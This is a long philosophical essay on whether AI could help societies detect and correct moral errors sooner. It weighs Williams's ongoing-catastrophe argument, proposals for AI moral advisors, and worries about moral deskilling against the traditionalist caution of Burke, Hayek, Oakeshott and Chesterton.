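# Whether AI Could Find Moral Errors Sooner, and What Slow Moral Correction Has Cost

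## The dispute and its terms

A norm is a shared rule, upheld by law or custom, about what people may, must or must not do. Societies revise their norms, but this has often taken generations. Slavery and the binding of girls' feet once had the support of law or custom, and few people now defend either. Artificial intelligence (AI) may speed up such revisions by changing what people can find out, how they argue and how fast the technology around them changes. The dispute is over whether AI, if it speeds up moral change, would also help people discover moral mistakes sooner, and whether that would be a gain.

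Traditionalists, who hold that long-standing norms deserve a presumption in their favour because they have survived trial, have reason to doubt that AI could find moral errors sooner. Many generations have lived under an old norm, so any harm it does has had time to show. If AI helps a society replace its norms every few years, the society may drop new norms before anyone can tell which were mistakes. The objection goes back to Edmund Burke and Friedrich Hayek, and Crooked Timber's *Why I am (Still) a Conservative (For Now)* makes a current version of it, based on deference to "the condensed knowledge of the past". In Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson has a related worry, that norms now change quickly while competition between cultures has become too weak to eliminate the bad ones, and that digital minds would change faster still. But Hanson thinks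 digital minds might solve the problem, since they would face much harsher competition.

The counterargument is that people suffer under a bad norm while everyone else waits for the evidence. The long delay in abolishing slavery did terrible harm, and AI might expose the next such mistake sooner. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argued that present societies are probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it, and that finding it is therefore urgent. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further and would have AIs make most high-stakes decisions once they have passed certain tests. The counterargument requires only that AI help people find their mistakes.

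AI could speed up moral change, as both sides tend to assume, but it could also slow or stop it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give some reason to expect faster change in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI that accelerates research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and that decisions that are hard to reverse would then arrive in quick succession. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) built a mathematical model of how norms develop in a population that uses AI often. They warn that if developers align AI to human values in a way that does not adapt as those values change, the result could be value lock-in, in which a set of values becomes so fixed that it is very hard to correct later.

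### Detection, acceptance and correction

A moral error is a seriously wrong norm or practice that the society keeping it thinks is acceptable. Detection happens when someone first has good grounds for thinking it an error. Acceptance follows when those with the power to change the norm come to agree. Correction happens when the practice actually ends, which may be long after a legislature has voted against it. The correction lag is the time between detection and correction.

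One person can detect a moral error, even without any influence. But detection can fail when the relevant knowledge is scattered, as an example from Williams shows. A philosopher knows that conscious beings should be protected, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to design a fishing net that spares them. Dolphins are no safer until someone combines the three and the conclusion reaches the fishermen or a legislature that can regulate them. A language model that has learned from the writings of all three professions seems well suited to combining what they know, but persuading the fishermen is a separate task.

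Evidence may do little for that second job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* summarises the work of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who found that neither campaigns about the harm to health nor arguments from bodily autonomy and gender equality ended female genital cutting in Sudan. On Bicchieri's account, people often follow a social norm because they see others following it and believe that others expect it of them, even if they privately don't value it. In Sudan the expectations concerned chastity, beauty and parental love, and information about infection did not change them.

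People can also accept that a practice is wrong without correcting it. Williams points to American towns laid out so that residents need a car. Even if the residents all agreed tomorrow that private cars should be given up, they would still have to rebuild the towns. Sometimes the obstacle is only weak motivation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people in Western societies find factory farming hard to justify, yet most of the population still eats its products.

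The stages should be kept apart because detecting an error earlier does not necessarily mean correcting it earlier. Suppose someone detects an error in 1900, the government accepts the point in 1940 and the practice ends in 1950. The correction lag is fifty years. If a new tool moves detection to 1870 but nothing else changes, the practice still ends in 1950, the lag grows to eighty years and no victim benefits. Earlier detection is a gain only if it brings correction forward. It may well do so, since dissenters who start thirty years sooner may also win sooner, but that depends on how societies respond to evidence, and a better tool does not guarantee it.

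Not every change in moral norms is a correction. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines how people's moral preferences shift over time and how this complicates AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. How an AI system should respond to a shift depends on whether it was arbitrary or came from adopting new values, and methods that learn only from people's choices are bad at identifying how and why a preference changed. Even sincerely adopting new values can be a mistake, so a system that tracked moral opinion perfectly would still have no way to tell improvement from decline.

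### Missed errors and false alarms

A missed error is a moral error that people either don't detect or leave in place. A false alarm is a sound norm wrongly judged to be a moral error. If a society acts on a false alarm, the result may be a premature reform, which is a harmful change of norm made on too little evidence.

Turning up a smoke detector's sensitivity makes it catch more fires but also causes more false alarms. Only a better sensor reduces both missed fires and false alarms. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns this difference. AI can clearly produce a lot of moral criticism of existing norms, which is like turning up the sensitivity. It is much harder to establish whether AI is also better at telling bad norms from good ones.

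How far to trust a tool that flags moral errors also depends on how common those errors are. In an invented case, a tool examines 1,000 norms, catches 90 per cent of the moral errors among them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound norms. If 200 of the norms are errors, the tool raises 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, so about seven in ten are right. If only 20 are errors, it raises 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, so fewer than one in six is right, although the tool is equally accurate in both cases. A traditionalist, who thinks that long trial has already removed most bad norms, expects something like the second case and can distrust the tool's flags without denying that it works. Someone can also be sure that a society has some grave moral errors and consistently expect most flags to be false.

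A false alarm about a norm can do more harm than a false fire alarm. A household that leaves the building for nothing loses ten minutes, but a society that abandons a sound norm may struggle to restore it. Littlejohn, in *Society is Not Software*, objects on these lines to a policy adviser with a background in technology who regarded social problems as bugs that suitable legislation could patch. If reforms could be undone as easily as software patches, false alarms would do little harm and there would be little reason for caution. But value lock-in would make a missed error nearly permanent.

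The comparison fails in one important respect, because the owner can check the detector's alarm by looking in the kitchen, but nobody can check a norm that way. People do not even agree on what they would be looking for.

### What "error" assumes

Calling a norm an error assumes that there is something for it to be wrong about. Moral realists take this literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines their position as the view that moral claims purport to report facts, that they are true if they get the facts right, and that some of them are true. For a realist, a whole society can be mistaken about slavery much as it can be mistaken about the age of the Earth, and detecting a moral error is a discovery in the ordinary sense.

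Realists need a way to confirm a moral discovery. One proposal, from Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, is to find which AI system does best on questions whose answers people can verify, then ask that system the philosophical questions whose answers they can't verify. This assumes that skill on the first kind of question carries over to the second, which nobody can check directly.

Realism also does not imply that people could have discovered every moral truth at any time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Nagel thinks that the reasons against slavery existed long before they were recognised, and that anyone who reasoned well enough could have found them. But he argues that people in feudal societies could not have grasped the reasons for freedom of expression and religion, because they had no modern idea of the individual's autonomy in relation to the state.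 If he is right, a medieval error-finder might have condemned slavery without recognising the case for free speech.

Other people judge a norm by the society's own deeper commitments. A society that believes in punishing only the guilty but jails people on rumour is wrong by its own standards, and people can point this out without settling whether moral facts exist. Detecting an error then means finding a conflict between a practice and a principle, or a false factual belief that hides the conflict. AI should be at its best in this work, which is largely reading widely and comparing. The approach is weak when dissidents reject the deeper commitments themselves, because by this standard a society that was consistently cruel on principle would have no error to find.

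Relativists hold that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. In one version, whatever a society currently believes is right for that society, so no norm it approves of can be an error, and AI would have no such errors to find. Other versions allow for moral error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) explains that relativists can base moral truth on what the fundamental standards of a society's code warrant, which may differ from what its members think. These relativists can use the method described in the previous paragraph, but they face the same problem with dissidents.

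In *Friends with the good*, Pérez-Navarro (2023) makes moral truth relative to the context in which someone assesses a claim. People today can then call an earlier society's moral claims simply false, while staying open to changing their own minds later. Jesse Prinz regards a change from one set of values to another as conversion rather than moral progress. He allows that the change may still improve well-being, stability or consistency, which people value for reasons outside morality. A reader who agrees with Prinz can follow the dispute by reading "harmful" or "unstable" wherever others write "wrong".

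One can also defend moral progress while rejecting independent moral facts, as Sauer does in *Moral Teleology*. The philosopher Philip Kitcher treats morality as a way of solving the problems of living together, and he describes "progress from" a bad situation rather than toward a final goal. Bentham's Bulldog says that reflective AIs should look for moral facts if there are any, and if there are none, should work out a compromise among the views people would hold after ideal reflection.

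So nearly everyone can take part in the dispute, except those who think that present approval makes a norm right. The accounts differ over what an AI system would have to find, but this difference matters less for the best-known historical cases. Slavery caused death and suffering on a vast scale, and a realist, a critic who appeals to a society's own principles and a relativist like Prinz can all count that against it. The choice of account matters more where people disagree about whose suffering counts, as they do over animals and may soon do over digital minds.

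### Where the views part

Those who expect AI to expose moral errors see three uses for it. It could gather evidence of harm from more records and testimony than any commission could read. It could model the consequences of keeping or changing a norm. It could also help dissenters who lack money or education to state their case, and bring that case to readers who would not otherwise see it. The first two uses mainly affect detection, though good modelling might also reduce false alarms. Only the third directly affects acceptance, and none of the three ends a practice by itself.

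Bentham's Bulldog argues that people might not believe AIs whose moral answers contradicted their beliefs, and that most people probably would not care much if a superintelligent AI announced that the suffering of wild animals mattered a great deal. This is part of the case for handing decisions to AIs outright. Once an AI detected a moral error, it could be corrected sooner because people would not have to accept the finding first. But people would also lose the chance to catch a false alarm, so a great deal would depend on the conditions that Bentham's Bulldog sets for the handover, which include strong evidence of alignment, a record of good decisions at lower stakes and a willingness in the AIs to revise their values.

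Much of the remaining disagreement is about history. People dispute how much harm delay has done, whether bad norms lasted because people did not know better or because some of them benefited, and whether earlier information technologies such as the printing press made reform happen sooner. They also disagree about whether a model that has learned from a society's writings will simply repeat that society's norms, whether anyone can predict the long-run effects of changing a norm, and whether governments will benefit more from AI than dissenters will. People who agreed on all of this could still differ over how many false alarms to accept to catch one more error.

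## The case that AI could find moral errors sooner

The case for using AI to look for moral errors depends on there being serious errors left to find. Williams, who wrote in 2015 and did not discuss AI, gives detailed reasons for thinking there are. He focuses on the largest moral errors, which he calls moral catastrophes. To count as one, a wrong must be serious, closer to killing or enslaving people than to insulting them. It must also have about a million victims a year, roughly the number of Jews the Nazis killed in each year of the Holocaust. Finally, responsibility must be widespread, as it was for American slavery, where the blame extends to people who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced.

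### Why some grave error is likely

Williams begins with an inductive argument from past societies to the present one. He doubts that anyone can name more than a few societies, other than his own, that avoided oppressive discrimination, unnecessary wars and routine torture. Many of the people responsible for these wrongs were sincere. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, yet thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. That was real progress, but they could not see how much more was needed. People today also know how far their values have come without knowing how far they have to go. Williams's parents grew up when racial segregation was taken for granted, so if present values are right, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He thinks it naive to suppose that this generation has also got everything else right.

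Williams says that he is no historian and that his view of past wrongdoers is largely an impression. His argument is also odd in that it condemns past societies by present values and then concludes that those values are probably flawed. This does not weaken the argument much. If present values are right about the past, nearly every society has made grave errors and the induction stands. If they are badly wrong, present society is already in error.

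A better objection is that errors may be getting rarer, since each generation inherits the corrections of the last. Williams answers that a generation free of grave errors would probably follow one that had very few, and his parents' generation had far more than that. He adds that values are unlikely to have settled while social and technological change is accelerating. A traditionalist could agree and conclude that the change should slow down.

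Williams's other argument, which he calls disjunctive, adds up the many separate ways a society could be wrong and does not depend on history. A society could misjudge who counts morally, what is good for them, how binding promises are, how to share burdens fairly, how to punish, or how much it owes the distant poor or future generations. It can also go wrong in opposite directions on the same question. If a human fetus has the same right to life as an adult, the United States permits the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If consciousness is what counts, and a pig has even a hundredth as much as a person, then killing a hundred million pigs a year is comparably bad. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter, American culture may be pressing about a million women a year to accept the burdens of an accidental pregnancy for no good reason.

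Suppose someone is 95% confident, for each of 15 practices, that it is not catastrophically wrong. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95^15, or about 46%. The chance that at least one practice is catastrophically wrong is therefore about 54%, even though each looks safe on its own.

The result depends on errors in different practices being independent. The table gives the chance of at least one error under four assumptions, all with a 5% chance of error per practice.

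| How the 15 possible errors are related | Chance of at least one error | Expected number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All stand or fall together | 5% | 0.75 |
| Five groups of three, each standing or falling together | 23% | 0.75 |
| Independent | 54% | 0.75 |
| Mutually exclusive | 75% | 0.75 |

Williams thinks that 54% is too low, partly because some of the errors exclude each other. A society cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But he does not mention that other errors have a common source, which lowers the figure. If the suffering of animals matters as much as that of people, for example, then farming, fishing and animal experiments may all be wrong.

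The last column matters more for deciding what to do. If either all of the possible errors are real or none are, there is a 95% chance of no catastrophe and a 5% chance of fifteen, which gives the same expected number as the other cases. Someone who wants to reduce the total harm therefore has about as much reason to search for errors whichever row is correct.

The level of confidence in each practice makes a much larger difference. If a traditionalist is 99% rather than 95% confident that each practice is acceptable, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe drops to 14%. With 30 practices at 95%, it rises to 79%. Williams chose his figures for illustration and thinks that a full list would have many more than 15 practices. A traditionalist can avoid the conclusion only by being extremely confident about many questions on which thoughtful people disagree, including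 prisons, poverty and the treatment of animals. But the argument doesn't help identify the error, because someone who accepts it still thinks that each practice on the list is 95% likely to be acceptable.

### Preparing for an error nobody has identified

One response is to guard against every possible error separately, as people do when they give up meat because they are unsure whether animals matter. Williams thinks this soon fails. A country may be fighting too many foreign wars or too few, and no policy is safe against both mistakes. Precautions also compete for money, and people can't guard against an error nobody has thought of.

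He therefore looks for preparations that would help whatever the error turns out to be. A society will have to recognise the error and then be able to stop committing it. To speed up recognition, he wants faster intellectual progress in ethics and science, and better ways for sound ideas to spread. To make stopping easier, he wants societies to save money for the costs of transition and to avoid laws that bind their successors. His example is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. He prefers laws that lapse unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

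Williams thinks these preparations deserve sacrifice on the scale of a war. He argues that wars to end slavery and stop the Holocaust were worth fighting, and that the unknown catastrophe is probably of similar size. If it would speed progress, he would consider lowering living standards to pay for science and education, reducing privacy so that researchers could collect more data, and having schools concentrate on the most talented children. He would even consider a medical system that prioritizes keeping people productive over prolonging the lives of the old and dying.

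A rough calculation shows why Williams is willing to consider extreme measures. If there is a 54% chance of an error that harms a million people a year, ending it ten years sooner would spare 5.4 million people on average, and a programme with a one-in-ten chance of achieving this would still spare 540,000. But the one-in-ten chance is invented, and Williams leaves the question of how to speed up intellectual progress to others. The wars he mentions were also fought against wrongs that were already known. He still thinks extreme measures may be justified, though he admits that if they took away enough freedom and happiness, they might themselves be among the things that later generations have to reverse.

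AI could make his conclusion much easier to accept. If AI can do much of the intellectual work, a society might recognise its errors sooner without giving up privacy or care for the dying. In its strongest form, the case is that a grave moral error probably exists, that each year of delay may harm a million people, and that AI, which companies are already building for other reasons, could shorten the delay.

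### Artificial moral advisors

Philosophers proposed tools of this kind before current language models existed. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) described software that would tell people which option best fits their own values. Giubilini and Savulescu think such software is needed because people lack the time to gather the relevant facts, let bias distort their judgement and are often too weak-willed to act on it. Governments have similar failings. The response to plague outbreaks in Zaire and India in the 1990s included military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not prompt the same measures.

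The advisor would first learn the user's values, either by being told them or by asking what the user thinks is right in various situations. It would then collect facts about the available options and rank them by how well they fit those values. Giubilini and Savulescu modelled it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, whereas the advisor's would depend on the user's values. A panel of moral experts would set limits on its advice, such as never recommending killing or theft.

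Such an advisor could expose an error by giving an answer the user did not expect. Suppose a user wants to do as much good as possible, and the advisor recommends giving away half their income. The user might decide to give a third, or might conclude that the principle was too demanding. Either way, the user has found a conflict between principle and practice and adjusted one of them. Philosophers call the result of such adjustments reflective equilibrium.

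This works only if a person's values conflict with what they are doing. An AI might have told a slaveholder in 1750 that owning slaves contradicted his belief that all souls were equal before God. If he believed instead that some people were born to serve, the AI would have helped him run the plantation. The experts' limits would not necessarily have protected the slaves either, because a panel of respected moral experts in 1750 could easily have included defenders of slavery.

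Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that an advisor built on the user's values gives the user little reason to question them. Lara and Deckers are even more critical of machines that would make moral decisions for people. Widespread nineteenth-century views about slavery and women now seem wrong, and some of today's views probably will too. A society that let machines decide would lose the disagreement through which such views change.

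Lara and Deckers instead propose an assistant that asks questions, as Socrates did. The user proposes a judgement, and the assistant checks the facts behind it, asks what its key terms mean, points out contradictions and fallacies, and sets out what ethicists have argued about the issue. The user has the last word. The assistant could also warn users who are too tired or hungry to think well. This approach is closer to a general method for finding moral errors, because the user's values are open to question too. But Lara and Deckers would also have the assistant tell users when they depart a long way from common sense, so that they think again. This should reduce false alarms, but it could also make moral errors harder to find, since it would have given an early abolitionist a reason to hesitate.

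Giubilini has since accepted part of the criticism. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), Giubilini and other colleagues fault the earlier advisors, including Giubilini's own, for ignoring how often people change their values or are unaware of them. They propose training a language model on a person's past decisions and stated views to help that person notice such changes. Researchers have also begun to build advisors. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes one that combines several language models.

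All of these tools are for individuals, and a society can keep a bad norm even if many individuals reason well. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says that advanced AI could strengthen the processes that help a civilisation most, including "noticing and correcting our mistakes", and could make civilisation wiser and more compassionate. For this to happen, it says, people must first keep enough oversight of AI to correct the AI's own mistakes.

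The passage is about mistakes in general, but other parts of the document discuss ethics directly. Askell and colleagues treat ethics as an open field of inquiry, like unsolved problems in physics or mathematics, and say Claude might one day understand it better than people do. They also want AI to help people reflect on ethics in ways those people would endorse. These are the hopes of a company that sells the models, and the document gives no evidence that AI has had such effects.

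Some of the constitution's other instructions could slow the detection of moral errors. By default, Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions and present several perspectives where people lack a moral consensus. Americans had no moral consensus about slavery in 1850, so a model following these defaults would have reported the facts of slavery accurately and could have made the abolitionists' case on request, but it generally would not have volunteered the view that slavery should end. There are good reasons for this restraint in a product that people of all parties use, but it means a company can build a model capable of detecting a moral error and still not want the model to announce it.

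### From better reasoning to earlier correction

Even if AI becomes better than people at moral reasoning, a bad practice will end sooner only if someone applies the AI to existing norms, the AI reliably flags the bad ones, the findings reach people with power, those people accept the findings and act on them, and their institutions allow it.

Williams's argument requires only one error out of many possible ones, but earlier correction requires every step to succeed. If there are five independent steps, each 80% likely to succeed, the chance that all succeed is about 33%. Advocates can reply that a one-in-three chance of ending a catastrophe early is well worth having. They can also deny that the steps are independent, since an AI that is good at finding errors may also be good at explaining them and at designing a transition that people can afford.

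The sources disagree most about whether people would believe the AI. Lara and Deckers expect people to trust a good assistant more than a human adviser, because it would lack many human weaknesses. They accept that it could not directly give anyone the will to act, but they hope good arguments and virtual-reality scenes of distant people's suffering would help.

Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, expect nearly the opposite. They cite studies in which people preferred machines whose moral judgements matched their own. They also describe what psychologists call do-gooder derogation, in which people protect their self-image by belittling those who seem morally superior. A machine that criticised its users' way of life would be an obvious target, especially since many people already distrust AI. This is a prediction, as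 they knew of no study that had tested for the effect with moral machines. If they are right, companies have a commercial reason to sell AI advisors that agree with their customers, and those advisors would find few moral errors.

### Whether people would come to agree

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent advice to reduce moral disagreement a good deal. Much of that disagreement may come from disagreement about facts, or from mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise once they were pointed out. AI seems well suited to resolving both, and they think it will probably come to reason about ethics better than any human can. This would help a great deal in correcting any norm that rests on a false belief about who suffers.

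They still doubt that most people would end up with the same moral views, because removing mistakes does not remove differences in where people start or how they choose to reflect. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together, but after a hundred miles they are far apart. On this view, people agree as much as they do today partly because they have not reflected much.

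People may also not want the advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and most people might use AI the same way. Even someone willing to listen might not be moved by an argument that takes an enormous amount of reflection to appreciate. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

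They think the doubt holds whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the truth may seem alien to most people and require more of them than they want to give. People who suspected this might avoid finding out. If there are none, it is hard to see why people who begin with different values would all reach the same conclusions, however well they reason.

Advocates of using AI to find moral errors can accept most of this, because they need much less agreement. Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a future that is nearly as good as possible, and in its view even a small remaining disagreement could lose most of the value. Ending a particular practice requires only that enough powerful people oppose it, though they may do so for different reasons. Forethought grants that people with very different ideals can agree on first priorities such as curing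 easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty. Many of the moral errors that people now recognise, including slavery, also seem to be problems that people with different ideals can agree to end.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that people with different values could bargain. Someone who cares a lot about animals could pay a shop to cut its prices for meat alternatives, and the shopkeeper would not have to change any moral opinion. A minority that detected a moral error could then reduce the harm without first persuading others. But the minority would need money or power, and the victims would need someone to bargain for them, which is a particular problem for animals.

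The point about advisers is harder to answer. A slaveholder with a superintelligent assistant could have asked it for the best replies to the abolitionists. Because people can choose which reasoning to ask for, AI must do more than make good moral reasoning available if it is to help correct errors.

### Whether moral advice weakens judgement

People who always follow a navigation app tend to lose some of their ability to find their own way. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) consider whether moral advice could similarly weaken people's ability to make moral judgements, an effect philosophers call moral deskilling. Users who follow an advisor's recommendations might behave well while it works. But if they had never understood its reasons, they would be no better at judging for themselves when it failed, and might be worse for lack of practice. The argument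 is conceptual, and the paper gives no measurements of people's moral judgement before and after using such an advisor.

If deskilling happens, it could limit how much AI helps people find moral errors. Understanding why stealing from a friend is wrong lets a person judge cases that nobody has described to them, which just being told that it is wrong does not. A society that took its moral conclusions from AI might correct one error quickly but become less able to notice the next, which could be an error in the AI's advice.

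Kenward and Sinclair fear that reliance on such machines would also preserve existing norms. People usually change their moral views because other people argue with them, set an example or make sacrifices for a cause. Someone who takes moral questions to a machine hears less from such people. Kenward and Sinclair compare the likely result to English employment law, parts of which still reflect the old relation of master and servant because later rules were built on top of them. In their view, programming the machines with more progressive values would not solve the problem, because the engineers would have no democratic authority to choose those values and users might reject the advice.

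Landes and colleagues reply that the danger depends on design. They distinguish between learning from an authority and learning by inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she has to trust him, but if he points at the window, she can see for herself. They favour the Socratic assistant because it would work in the second way, raising considerations and leaving the conclusion to the user. They mention a study in which professional Go players improved after observing how AI programs played. However, Go players can learn from who wins, and moral advice has no comparable test.

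Such an advisor would be hard to get right. Users must take it seriously enough to think about what it asks, but not so seriously that they obey it. A leading question can work as an instruction, and a tired user may just want the answer. Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, argues that people will keep deliberating because machines cannot bear responsibility, which leaves the user answerable for the decision. But Kenward and Sinclair point to transport accidents in which people relied too much on an autopilot, and being answerable evidently did not keep those people attentive.

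Advocates can also point out that people already rely on others for moral guidance. Kenward and Sinclair note that even some non-religious Jews ask rabbis to decide medical dilemmas for them. Askell and colleagues consider reliance on AI healthy when people's trust depends on how reliable the AI is, as it should with a doctor or an encyclopedia. People can often check an AI's reliability on factual claims about harm, but they mostly cannot do so for moral verdicts, and a handful of AI models could give the same mistaken verdict to far more people than any rabbi advises. Advocates who accept these limits can still support using AI to gather facts and expose contradictions, and can ask for several independently built advisors so that users hear them disagree.

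## The traditionalist case for slow moral correction

The traditionalist argument would apply even to an AI that reasoned excellently about ethics. Traditionalists think that people learn whether a norm is sound mainly by living under it, and that much of what people learn this way they never put into arguments.

### Knowledge that nobody can state

Edmund Burke made this case in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). Burke, a member of the British Parliament, was attacking revolutionaries who wanted to rebuild French society from a theory of natural rights. He thought that each person's own stock of reason was small, and that people did better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". Much of this capital was what he called prejudice, a settled moral feeling that people act on without working out the reasons. He argued that prejudice is ready in an emergency,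 when someone reasoning from scratch might still hesitate. He praised thinkers who looked for the hidden wisdom in an old prejudice instead of attacking it.

In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that moral practices spread because the groups that happened to follow them grew faster in population and wealth. Nobody needed to know why a practice worked, so norms could hold knowledge that nobody had put there. As a result, people inherit rules that they often dislike, "whose significance they usually fail to understand" and whose validity they can't prove. A merchant who repays a distant stranger, for example, sees only the lost money, but such honesty makes possible trade that benefits thousands of people the merchant will never meet.

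According to Reason's *The Moral Glue* (1988), Hayek called morals "a distinct second endowment", which people owe to cultural evolution and not to reason. In *The Errors of Constructivism* (1978), he used "constructivism" to mean the belief that people can alter their institutions at will because people made them. He did not want to stop all change and refused to call himself a conservative, though he admitted in *Why I Am Not a Conservative* (1960) that defenders of liberty are often on the same side as people who resist change.

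The philosopher Michael Oakeshott gave a reason why people can't just write this knowledge down. He distinguished technical knowledge, which can be put in a manual, from practical knowledge, which people acquire only by taking part in an activity. Nobody becomes a good cook just by reading a cookbook. As Smyth notes in *There Is No Such Thing as a Political Conservative*, Oakeshott thought even approval and disapproval were only "an abstract and imperfect way" of describing what people know about how to behave. On this view, a complete list of a society's moral rules would leave out much of its morality.

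The English writer G. K. Chesterton turned the same caution into a rule for reformers. He imagined a reformer who comes across a fence in a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton thought that someone who can't see the use of a fence is the wrong person to remove it. The reformer should first find out why it is there, and may then be allowed to take it down.

### How slowness filters out mistakes

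Burke thought the results of a moral change often came late. An arrangement that does harm at first may turn out to be excellent, and "very plausible schemes, with very pleasing commencements" often end badly. He therefore wanted reformers to take small steps and watch the effect of each before taking the next. He accepted that this might take many years and thought it should. He also said he had never seen a plan that could not be improved by people much less clever than its author, and slow reform gives those people time to speak.

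Suppose a change of norm does harm that takes 20 years to show. If 50 towns make the change at once, all of them are harmed before anyone knows. If only two make it and the rest wait, then even if nobody predicted the harm, it is limited to those two towns, and people can compare them with the other 48.

If a town changes an important norm every five years, it will have made at least three more changes by the time the first one's harm appears, and people will struggle to tell which change caused it. More frequent proposals from AI would therefore be harder to learn from, even if each were as good as the proposals people make now.

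In the same example, if the new norm was an improvement, slowness leaves 48 towns under the worse one for 20 years, which is 960 town-years of avoidable harm. People also learn much less from slow change if every town changes together, because no town is left unchanged for comparison. The filtering comes mainly from local trial, and slowness helps by giving the trial time to finish.

Burke expected people to use this delay to see the effects of a reform and adjust it. Hayek was more doubtful that they could see those effects, and *The Fatal Conceit* has a section called "The Impossibility of Observing the Effects of Our Morality". If he was right, watching two towns for 20 years might teach their neighbours little. Bad norms would disappear only as the groups that followed them declined or copied others, which could take centuries. Traditionalists would also have very little direct evidence,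 beyond a norm's survival, that it was good.

Events in France seemed to support Burke. Little more than two years after he published the *Reflections*, the revolutionaries executed the king, and the Reign of Terror and a military dictatorship followed. But his book contained serious errors, including false details about the crowd's attack on the royal family at Versailles. The revolutionaries also replaced a whole system of government, so their failure is weak evidence about the danger of correcting one norm at a time.

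### Why a faster detector is not enough

A tool that finds moral errors has to work from evidence, and the evidence about a norm is often lopsided. For example, the costs of a rule that shops must close on Sundays are easy to measure, because shops lose sales and customers complain. The rule's main benefit may be that friends and relatives have the same day free, which nobody records.

Suppose the rule does 4 units of harm and 5 of good, so it is worth keeping. Human researchers find 2 units of the harm and 1 of the good, and conclude that the rule does slightly more harm than good. An AI system then searches far more records and finds all 4 units of harm, but still only 1 of the good. The rule now looks much worse. The more thorough search has made the estimate less accurate, because it found more of the harm but no more of the good.

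Hayek's theory implies that this will happen often. On Standpoint's account of his position, traditional moral practices can't meet the standards of proof that admirers of science demand, so they are bound to look unreasonable. A detector that flags every norm without a visible purpose would catch many cruel and pointless rules, but it would also flag the useful ones that nobody can explain, and its report wouldn't distinguish the two. Feser (2003), in *Hayek on Tradition*, observes that educated people already reject traditional morality partly because its followers don't try to justify it. An AI trained on written arguments could easily pick up this attitude.

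Burke complained that foreigners judged English opinion by a few pamphleteers, whom he compared to half a dozen grasshoppers filling a field with noise while thousands of cattle rested silently under an oak. People who are content with a norm rarely write about it, so a language model may likewise learn far more from those who are not. But silence is poor evidence of contentment. Most slaves in the Americas also left no written opinion of slavery, often because their owners kept them from learning to write.

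Burke also thought that finding faults was the easy part of reform. He wrote that the defects of an old institution are plain to see, whereas critics can hardly find defects in something that has never existed. When a detector compares an old norm with a proposed replacement, the comparison is therefore unfair, because the old norm has centuries of recorded failures and the new one has none. He even said that people who spend their time "finding and displaying faults" are generally unfit to reform anything, because they have no practice in recognising what is good. An AI system built only to flag errors would also lack that practice.

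A related argument is that norms may work only in combination. Parents who defend their household rules one at a time tend to lose the argument, because each rule allows a reasonable exception. A child may be allowed to stay up late once, then on weekends, until there is no bedtime at all. A tool that examined a society's norms separately could classify each one as dispensable even though people depended on the whole set.

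Advocates of AI can reply that it could look for a norm's hidden benefits as well as its harms. It could read the debates from the time the norm began, compare places that kept it with places that dropped it, and ask followers what they would miss. Under Chesterton's rule, reformers must do this research, and AI could do it much faster, so the rule would be a reason to use a well-designed detector.

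A search for the wisdom in an old norm might always succeed, in which case finding some would prove little. Burke said that thinkers who looked for wisdom in an old prejudice seldom failed to find it, and he meant this as praise. But a language model can write a plausible purpose for almost any norm, including one that somebody introduced by mistake. A better test is whether the supposed purpose leads to a prediction that could turn out false. If Sunday closing protects time with relatives, relatives should meet less often in towns that have ended it. AI could help to check such predictions where records exist, but a norm introduced two years ago would still have only a two-year record.

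### Recent arguments about technology and AI

Many recent traditionalists worry less about AI's moral advice than about AI changing norms without anyone deciding to change them. In a Crooked Timber post, for example, the political scientist Kevin Munger argues that people gain experience only as fast as they live, while the information media deliver grows exponentially. Older people therefore can't adapt in time, and young people grow up so differently that a community loses its continuity without having voted on it. He does not claim that the new culture is worse. One commenter replied that Alvin Toffler gave a similar warning fifty years earlier in *Future Shock*, so either people can handle rapid change or the catastrophe has already happened.

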